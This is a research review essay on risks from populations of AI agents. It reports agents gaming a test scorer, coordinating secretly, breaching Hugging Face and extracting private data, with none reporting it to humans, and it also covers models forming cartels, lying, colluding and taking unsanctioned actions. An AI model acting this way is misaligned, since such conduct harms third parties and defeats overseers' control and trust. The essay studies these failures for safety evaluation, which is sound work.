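Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that under some conditions agents sharing something scarce do worse when they differ, contrary to what the flooded job queue suggests. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. If too many asked, the system overloaded, and those who had asked lost a point while those who had held back gained one. Otherwise, the scores were reversed.

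The agents used six very small language models from three families, of a size that could run inside a car or a medical monitor. Each model read the numbers of requests in recent rounds and predicted the next one. Outside code, which knew the capacity, converted that prediction into a probability *m* that there would be room. An agent then made a request with probability

*d* × *m* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *m*)

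where *d* is its disposition. An agent with *d* = 1 follows its model's prediction, and one with *d* = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five set-ups of increasing sophistication:

- identical agents that flip independent coins, each asking with probability capacity/7
- identical agents whose dispositions change with experience
- different models that always follow their predictions
- different models whose dispositions change with experience
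- the same again, with agents also forming groups of similar disposition, which Johnson calls tribes

When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads, and both set-ups that combined different models with learning did considerably worse. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, those two set-ups almost never overloaded it and did best. Coin-flipping at the stated rate overloads a resource with two places 32% of the time and one with five places 36% of the time. However, the two mixed set-ups left places unused when the resource was abundant, because on average only three or four agents made a request even when there was room for more.

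Johnson explains the pattern by the size of the groups, or tribes, that act together. The variance of total demand grows with the sum of the squares of the group sizes. That sum is 7 for seven independent agents, 19 (3² + 3² + 1²) for two tribes of three and one independent agent, and 49 for a single tribe of seven. A tribe of three overloads a resource with two places whenever its members all request it, but fits into one with four.

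This is weaker evidence against variety than it first appears. Under scarcity, the identical agents that learned from experience had the most overloads, so among learning agents the mixed ones did better. The coin-flippers also acted at a rate tuned to the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the other agents knew. Their success shows the value of acting independently at the right rate, which agents on different models could do equally well. Johnson advises a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging points to run identical, cheap firmware, but that works only if the firmware randomises separately in each vehicle. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013), a review of the theory behind such games, concludes that varied beliefs are necessary for sharing a scarce resource efficiently.

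*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* tested whether more capable models do better at the same kind of game. With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31% for coin flips. The runs also differed in personality prompts and in how they added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap.

In a further test, three of the larger models with the same personality prompt shared one place. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. The optimists overloaded it more because they asked too often on average, and their choices were almost uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each ask 80% of the time would overload a single place in 90% of rounds. Mixing in other kinds of agents would therefore have helped mainly by lowering the average rate of asking. Caution also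 had a drawback, since some agents that rarely asked were never served in 100 rounds.

### A better shared tool can produce worse decisions

People usually compare a population of identical agents to a field of a single crop, which does well until the wrong disease arrives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing one algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use.

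Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a private ranking. If both firms use it, the second to choose has to take the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own ranking instead, its first choice would often be someone else who is still available, and on average a ranking's first choice is better than its second. Independent rankings therefore give better results at equal accuracy, and still do when the algorithm is slightly more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither adopted it.

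A small example shows how this works. Take three candidates worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose that a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, by a factor of 0.5 for private rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of the person each firm hires is:

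| | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm ranks privately** | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 0.638 | 0.618 |

Using the algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 0.618 instead of 0.621, which makes this a social dilemma with a tiny loss. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 64% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a different hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. The argument is a good reason to test a shared tool with all its users at once, but it does not show that sharing is bad in general.

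### How alike are different companies' models?

An operator who wants variety might buy models from several companies. Whether this works depends on how much those models have in common. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as "Name a tree". "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, and in 28 categories a single answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. However, agreement on harmless questions like these is little evidence of whether two models would leak the same file.

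Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong answers per question. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. By the variance formula, averaging three equally good forecasters with that correlation reduces error variance about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. But some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible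 forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar objection to measurements of this kind. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each fail 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each fails half the test, so one might expect both to fail on 25% of questions, but they both fail on 41%. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and in some cases it reversed. They add that the correction can go too far, because it counts a weakness shared by all the models in a comparison as question difficulty. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

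*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) also found that a well-known study overstated how similar models' open-ended answers are. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed that study's similarity test. The paper still found some excess similarity after accounting for this.

For safety, why agents fail together matters less than whether they do. If fifty agents approve the same flawed trade because it is hard to judge, the loss is as great as if they had approved it because of a shared bias. But the remedy depends on the cause. Using another company's model can remove a bias specific to one model, but it doesn't make the trade easier to judge.

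In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing model families helps in teams of agents that wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. In the coding teams, several rounds of review cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. Yet some kinds of flaw became more common in the code that reviewers considered ready to use. Many of these were the same across model families, and mixed teams missed them too. On the hiring panels, including mixed ones, one agent with biased instructions made the others more biased, and the effect lasted after the researchers removed the instructions.

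Agents that talk to one another can become even more alike than their models already make them. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that agents lost more of their diversity of opinion in groups than when the same agents worked alone. In 53 runs, every agent that held a view ended on the same side. Mixing models seems to help with some tasks. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixed groups produced more varied ideas than groups running on one model, although some of its comparisons covered only five topics. Agents that produce more varied ideas can still all overlook the same security flaw.

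### Which tasks favour sameness, and which favour variety?

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured both sides of the trade-off with the same questions. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a colour. Some had no further goal, some earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and others earned one for giving a different answer. If an agent picks option *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, two copies of it agree with probability Σ *q*ᵢ². That number is their success rate when they need to match and their failure rate when they need to differ. The table shows how often two partners agreed:

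| Goal | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of the same model were the best at giving matching answers but the worst at giving different ones. They understood that they had to differ, and many reasoned explicitly that they should pick something obscure, but they often picked the same obscure thing. Pairing different models reduced agreement from 27% to 8%. Telling each copy to list up to a hundred valid answers and choose one at random reduced it to 12%, so an operator can get much of the benefit without a second model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at avoiding each other's answers.

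Near-identical agents suit tasks where they have to agree on a convention, such as a file format or which way to pull over for an ambulance. They can also be safer where one bad act, such as a leak, does nearly all the damage that twenty on the same day would do.

Variety is useful when agents check one another's work, search for different things, or could do serious harm by all acting at once. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, both will miss 1% of errors when their misses are independent, but 5.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that these shared failures are hard to notice because they look like agreement between independent reviewers. Reviewers should therefore reach their verdicts before seeing one another's, and they need different information or methods as well as different models.

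Agents that share a scarce resource need more than independence, because independent agents still overload it by chance, whichever models they run on. The variance formula gives zero when *c* is −1/(*N* − 1), meaning that each agent is slightly less likely to request the resource when another does. A rota achieves this. If seven vehicles take turns at two charging points, exactly two arrive each time. Seven copies of one model can follow a rota as well as seven different models can, as long as each copy's context includes its own place in the order.

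## What did the Hugging Face incident show about a few agents moving many?

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model. Although nobody had planned it as a study, the incident left a detailed record of how a behaviour spread through a large population of near-identical agents.

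The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a given flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks are impossible by accident, because the flaw doesn't lead to the code. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the most its models could do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' shared message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

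### Who joined, and when

The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on the group one counts:

| Group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Launched in the tests | tens of thousands | at most about 3.5% |
| Used the message board between July 8 and 13 | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| On the board at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | over 90% |

The first percentage assumes that OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents. The second is lower than the third, presumably because many of the 1,200 had stopped running before the attack or arrived after its peak.

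One agent started the board on the evening of July 8. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours 53 agents had posted, and within six hours 76 had. The next morning a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger compute budget. The first agent shared its notes with the second, which began assigning work to other agents.

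Most of this work was meant to fool the program that scored the test. The agents had soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw, so they looked for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the codes they had.

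By the early hours of July 11, about 20% of the 533 agents were involved in trying to get into Hugging Face. At about 04:40, one of them extracted private data. A second agent repeated the extraction and posted it on the board, and a third raised an alert and set up a place to organise the work. Participation began to climb steeply around 06:00 and eventually passed 90%, although some agents may have helped only briefly. That afternoon another agent gained deeper access and became one of the main organisers. The attack faded after about 01:30 on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

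About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. Sol's share was 10% in a set of transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for use of the board. Once on the board, Sol agents may therefore have joined the attack about half as often as the others. This inference is rough because the percentages are rounded and the Sol agents may have been active at different times from the others.

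### How far to trust the figures

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Sol was also one of the models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The number of agents on the board is fairly reliable because it comes from a simple text search, but the number of attackers and the reasons for joining depend on Sol's judgement.

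Other limits matter less for the overall pattern. The transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, usually to within a few minutes. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they point out.

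Two gaps in the evidence make it hard to tell what caused the spread. OpenAI supplied transcripts chosen for their links to the board or the attack, so the investigators had no comparison group of agents that never found the board. They also could not run the research model themselves, so they could not test what a copy would do in the same position without the messages.

### Evidence that a few agents moved the rest

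The rise from 20% to over 90% is the best evidence of influence. It happened within hours, and everyone in the group was already on the board, so the arrival of more willing agents can't explain it. *The Hugging Face cascade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the episode as a threshold cascade, in which participation climbs rapidly after an identifiable trigger.

Some agents also directed others. The newcomer that took over from the founder was one of 1,200 agents, but it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was about 20% on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other organisers had become more active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it, often through intermediaries. Because the sample is small, the true proportion of agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

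But this coordinator did not start the attack on Hugging Face, which had not been one of its priorities. It sent out assignments only after others had begun. Also, only a minority of the agents joined because of orders. When Sol sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most of the others seem to have read about the success and decided for themselves to join.

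Some agents gave up their own chances, and this is the behaviour that is hardest to explain without influence. Several of the board's projects needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. Other agents recruited volunteers and pressed those that hesitated. When one volunteer tried to put off its experiment by two hours, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds. The volunteer then appears to have decided to go ahead. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to agree, although many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances.

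### Evidence that the agents were already inclined to cheat

The agents on the board were far from a random sample. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, perhaps because they had more time to exhaust legitimate approaches.

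Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have served mainly to justify what they were doing anyway. Anderson still thinks the group made individual agents' failures worse and that bad behaviour spread between agents, but is unsure how strongly it spread. The article relies on what OpenAI had disclosed before the METR and Redwood investigation came out.

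Judging by their stated reasons, most of these agents joined because the attack looked useful for a goal they already had, which fits this account well. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning a favour. (An agent could have several reasons.) The investigators had no time to check Sol's sorting of the reasons in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

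Training had probably encouraged this too. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. The company later reviewed one of its training runs and found that agents had probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for it.

### News or numbers?

The selection of agents with impossible tasks explains which agents were on the board, but not why so many of them turned to Hugging Face on the same morning. Influence among the agents explains the timing, though it worked on agents that were ready to cheat. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then cited both the impossible task and its peers' behavior as reasons to go on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

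The agents may have responded to the number of others taking part, as in a threshold model, or to the news that the method worked, which copies of one model would tend to react to in the same way. Either response would produce a steep rise, and the incident doesn't separate them because every new success came with more agents taking part. Separating them would require showing some copies only the successful method and others only the crowd. Without that test, the rise from 20% to 90% can't be used to measure the agents' thresholds.

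How to prevent this depends on why the agents joined. If they joined because many others had, stopping the first hundred might have kept the rest out. But if they joined because they heard that another agent had succeeded, a single message from that agent would have been enough to draw them in, however few others had joined.

### Refusals, objections and reports

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its access. The investigators did not search every transcript for refusals, so there may be others. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents never joined the attack, and their reasons are unknown. Agents often noted that the attack was out of bounds but seldom changed course because of it.

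One objection did work. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The objector was apparently the agent whose success had set off the rush that week. This suggests that a single agent could restrain others as well as spur them on, at least on a small matter that an agent had raised with the group. No agent seems to have asked the board to call off the attack itself, so nobody knows whether a veto would have had any effect on it.

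No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered raising an alarm about other agents' misconduct, but none did. According to Sol's summary, some thought reporting was not their task and others saw no way to do it. Anderson suggests that few agents on the board were likely to object because it attracted those already cheating. Both explanations may be right. If Anderson's is, the lack of objections on the board is weak evidence about what the tens of thousands of agents elsewhere would have done.

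### Could another agent have started it?

If the board's founder had not created it, another agent would almost certainly have created one like it. OpenAI says agents had left messages for one another in a similar way on May 12, during training, and had coordinated through such boards again in June. OpenAI wiped the June board on July 6, but its senior responders had not grasped its significance. The tests resumed the next day, and in little more than a day agents had created two new boards. The second became the main board, and its founder did not know about the first. This history suggests that the model would keep producing such boards, although OpenAI attributes the incident as a whole to a rare and unexpected combination of events. The research model had also trained during the months when an earlier board was available.

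The founder apparently also prompted the search for access to Hugging Face on the morning of July 9. Other agents could have filled this role too, since agents in an unrelated training run had already gone to Hugging Face in May to look for a missing file. Without this founder, the attack might have come later or started from a different board.

It is harder to say whether the agent that first extracted private data was replaceable. That agent had also found the first working access the day before, so it took two of the decisive steps. Other agents found more ways in within twelve hours, but they could build on its success.

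Neither report identifies any of these influential agents as having an unusual disposition. Most or all of them were probably copies of the same research model, and the coordinator differed from the founder mainly in its larger budget. They stood out because one arrived early, one could keep working for longer, and one happened on a method that worked. A developer that screened its agents for a rare bad character would probably not have identified them in advance. Removing them would not have been a lasting remedy either. The eleven agents that Sol ranked as the attack's main organisers had all stopped running by early on July 12, and by the next day another agent was coordinating those that remained.

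## Do average alignment scores track the risk from many agents?

Before they release a model, developers mostly test it one agent at a time. They publish the results in a long report called a *system card*. Anthropic's cards include an automated behavioural audit, which scores the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations. According to *Section 4a*, a reader's summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that audit ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios. One of its main results is an overall level of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic reported in June that this level was low for Mythos 5 and similar to that of Opus 4.8, and later called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression.

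*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a typical example of a rate averaged over scenarios, from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for whether Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% figure alone doesn't show whether this happened in nearly half the sessions of every scenario, or in all the sessions of some scenarios and none of the others.

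Anthropic bases its judgement of risk on more than such averages. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about known misalignment, hidden misalignment and misalignment that appears only in some contexts. But tests with several agents are rare. In August, Anderson knew of only two examples in system cards: a set of basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, where models run competing businesses. There may be more by now, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, has a section titled "The Anti-Swarm".

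### What a low average guarantees

If total harm is the sum of each agent's harm, the average alignment score is the right measure. Correlation between agents makes the total vary more from month to month but doesn't change its long-run average.

A low average also limits rarer disasters. If agents misbehave at an average rate *p*, the chance that a share *s* or more of them misbehave at the same time is at most

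*p* / *s*

which is a case of Markov's inequality. With *p* at 1%, half the fleet can't misbehave together on more than 2% of days, however strongly the agents influence one another. Similarly, the chance that at least one of *N* agents misbehaves is at most *N* × *p*. So a low enough average would be sufficient for safety. The catch is that *p* has to be the rate in the deployed population, with all the other agents present. A rate measured on lone agents gives no such guarantee if company changes what they do.

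Copies of one model are easier to test in one respect. A random check will usually miss a single rogue among 99 honest agents, but a million copies in similar contexts can't include such a rogue, so any copy is representative of the rest.

Training that lowers the average may also thin the tail, and by a larger factor. Suppose the pull towards misbehaviour varies between situations according to a normal distribution. A model commits a minor violation when the pull is at least two standard deviations above its original average, and a severe one when it is at least four above. Training then lowers the average pull by one standard deviation:

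| | Situations with at least a minor violation | Situations with a severe violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.3% | 1 in 32,000 |
| After training, same spread | 0.13% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| After training, spread 25% wider | 0.8% | 1 in 32,000 |

If training improves the average without changing the spread, severe violations become about 110 times rarer and minor ones only 17 times rarer. But if it also widens the spread by a quarter, severe violations stay as common as before, even though the pass rate on ordinary scenarios still looks good.

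Training can also improve one trait at the expense of another. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it to run businesses and resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared in that benchmark.

### Similar averages, different behaviour

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, did so in 9 of 12, although Anthropic's audit had found similar levels of misaligned behaviour in the two models. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs notes that Fable 5 engaged much more with the other agents, which may explain the extra cartels.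 An audit that tests a model on its own would be unlikely to show this difference in engagement.

The average failure rate can also be low when the rate in one setting is high. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If this exercise were one of 1,150 equally weighted scenarios in an audit, it would raise the average failure rate by only 0.02 percentage points. According to Anderson, some agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. The 43 runs were therefore not fully independent, and a test of single agents had partly become a test of a group.

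Failures can share a cause that an average doesn't reveal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, so the average rate was about one in 120 million. Yet all four happened in tests built by the same partner, where Claude's instructions described an offline simulation but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. The rate among agents in that position must be far higher than one in 120 million. If a similar error affected a thousand agents on the same day, that higher rate would apply to all of them at once.

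Agents can cause harm together without any one of them doing something a test would mark as wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anderson recounts that the group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Those agents would have scored well if each subtask had been judged separately.

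A score for agents tested alone also doesn't measure how they respond to others, which shaped the outcome in both the naming games of Flint and colleagues and the mixed groups of Willis and colleagues. It can't show how the outcome changes with group size, or whether a fully cooperative population could resist its first defector.

### One agent compared with a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference directly by giving the same 12 jobs to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. In ten of the jobs, a client asked a consultancy for a business plan in a situation based on a US federal agency's action against a company. The other two were software projects. One was a news recommendation system, where false stories tended to get more views. The other decided which intensive-care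 patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

Every result received a business score and an ethics score, each between 0 and 1. For the consulting plans, a language model graded ethics against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. For the software, the ethics score came from the share of false stories recommended or sepsis cases missed.

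With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. In one job that Shen and colleagues describe, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent called the obvious plan predatory lending and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. It scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

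Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap between them in the consulting jobs. On the original scale of 1 to 7, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. Human raters who didn't know which plans came from teams also scored the teams' plans lower on ethics, at 0.38 on average compared with 0.72 for single agents' plans.

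The transcripts suggest why. Managers split each job into parts, and an agent asked only to project revenues rarely considered whom the plan would hurt. Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, which cut the objectors out of the project and left the plan unchanged. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, even when the work conflicted with what they had built.

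Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agentic work. Their estimates of the change in ethics scores show how well single-agent tests would have tracked the improvement:

| Setting | Team's score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same gap, Opus 4.5 | Change in single agent's score | Change in team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
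| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.17 |

In the news task, the single agent scored higher than the team by the same amount for both models, so both scores improved equally. In the other two settings, the teams improved a great deal while the single agent's score barely changed (neither change was statistically significant). A developer that tested only single agents would have overestimated how ethical the older model's teams were and then missed most of the teams' improvement. One reason may be that single agents in consulting often scored near the top of the scale already, which left little room for improvement.

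The sizes of these gaps probably don't apply to current models, since Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and its successor had already closed most of them. The effect also varies by developer. Claude Sonnet 4 showed similar gaps, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini did not show them consistently. That difference does not entirely reflect better alignment, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic cases a single agent follows its developer's rules and a team of the same agents does not, and they have good evidence for that.

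Groups can also be less competent than their members. Anthropic had four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. When a single agent had all the facts, every model tested chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. Because every model did almost perfectly alone, individual scores were almost no help in predicting which would do well in a group. A group that fails to use what only one member knows will probably also miss a warning from one member, though this experiment didn't test ethics.

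Competition can have a similar effect. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a way to collude secretly in two games and told them it was unfair and harmful to others. Across 12 models, safety-trained agents still used it when it gave them an advantage. One of the games rewards deception, so some of this may be ordinary play.

### Estimating rare failures

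A clean test record still leaves room for rare failures. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

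After 2,300 sessions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.13%. At that rate, a million agents that each met one such situation a day could still produce 1,300 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, which would cost $3 million at a dollar per trial, for a single kind of failure. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, so running one scenario a thousand times shows little about the others.

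The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues gets more information from a small test by using near misses. They measure each query's chance of producing the bad output, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability from the model, then fit a line to the ten queries most likely to produce it. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the probability for the worst query. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the bad output 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The factor is then two thirds, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

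The forecasts are useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Forecasts of how likely a whole deployment was to produce at least one specific harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Where they had to sample full answers, they needed at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total.

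The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. In a population of agents, each agent reads some of the other agents' output, so one failure can change what all the others see next. A tester could add messages from misbehaving agents to the test queries, but would have to guess their contents, and before July 2026 few testers would have thought to include a message board where hundreds of agents were planning a break-in.

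### Testing agents in company

Researchers can study interaction with fewer resources by surrounding one real agent with scripted partners and varying how badly the partners behave. Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned that any of them might lie. Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time when the rate was set higher, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Scripted partners are easy to control and repeat, but they can't show how real agents would react to the agent being tested.

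Measuring the risk from many agents requires a test in which all the agents are real, and the number of agents matters too. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours, each agent with its own virtual machine. As groups grew, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents got a much smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared code, so a test with ten agents would have overstated how well both models work in larger groups.

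Varying the mix requires even more testing. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and varied the share of members told to ignore ethics. Ethics scores rose with the share of well-behaved agents. But they fitted a straight line, which would hide a tipping point like those in the mixture curves of Willis and colleagues. To find such a point, a tester has to try many mixtures, and the number of possible mixtures grows quickly with group size. With five models, there are 70 possible mixtures in a group of four, 4,845 in a group of 16 and 814,385 in a group of 64.

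Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score for the population itself, which is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. If 90 agents pursue one goal and 10 pursue another that conflicts with it, the score is

2 × 90 × 10 / (100 × 99) = 18%

This score captures conflicts that no test of a single agent could show. But it averages over pairs and leaves out how agents handle their conflicts. Anthropic's three copies with conflicting orders would score the maximum, 100%, whichever model they ran on, although some models made peace far more often than others.

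The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues against relying on simulated dilemmas at all. Games such as the prisoner's dilemma are much simpler than real situations, models have read about them in training, and small changes in wording can alter the result. An agent may also cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, which would be false reassurance. (That was a better objection to earlier models than to those that organised the attack on Hugging Face.)

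The proposal is to measure the separate properties that produce cooperation or conflict. It groups them into five clusters: an agent's basic motives, its understanding of itself and others, its communication and commitments, its treatment of social norms, and its strategic skill. Examples include whether an agent keeps promises to its own disadvantage, whether it punishes those who break norms, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would then have to find out how each property affects groups. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, the version presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, distinguishes properties an agent shows in isolation from those that appear only in relation to other agents.

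Testers can check one property in many different situations, which makes the result less dependent on any one game. The response rule would be one of the properties that can only be tested with other agents present. The foundation acknowledges that the list may omit or misdefine something important. An agent may also show a property in one group and not in another. The foundation therefore keeps simulations to check predictions, such as whether agents with certain properties will cooperate.

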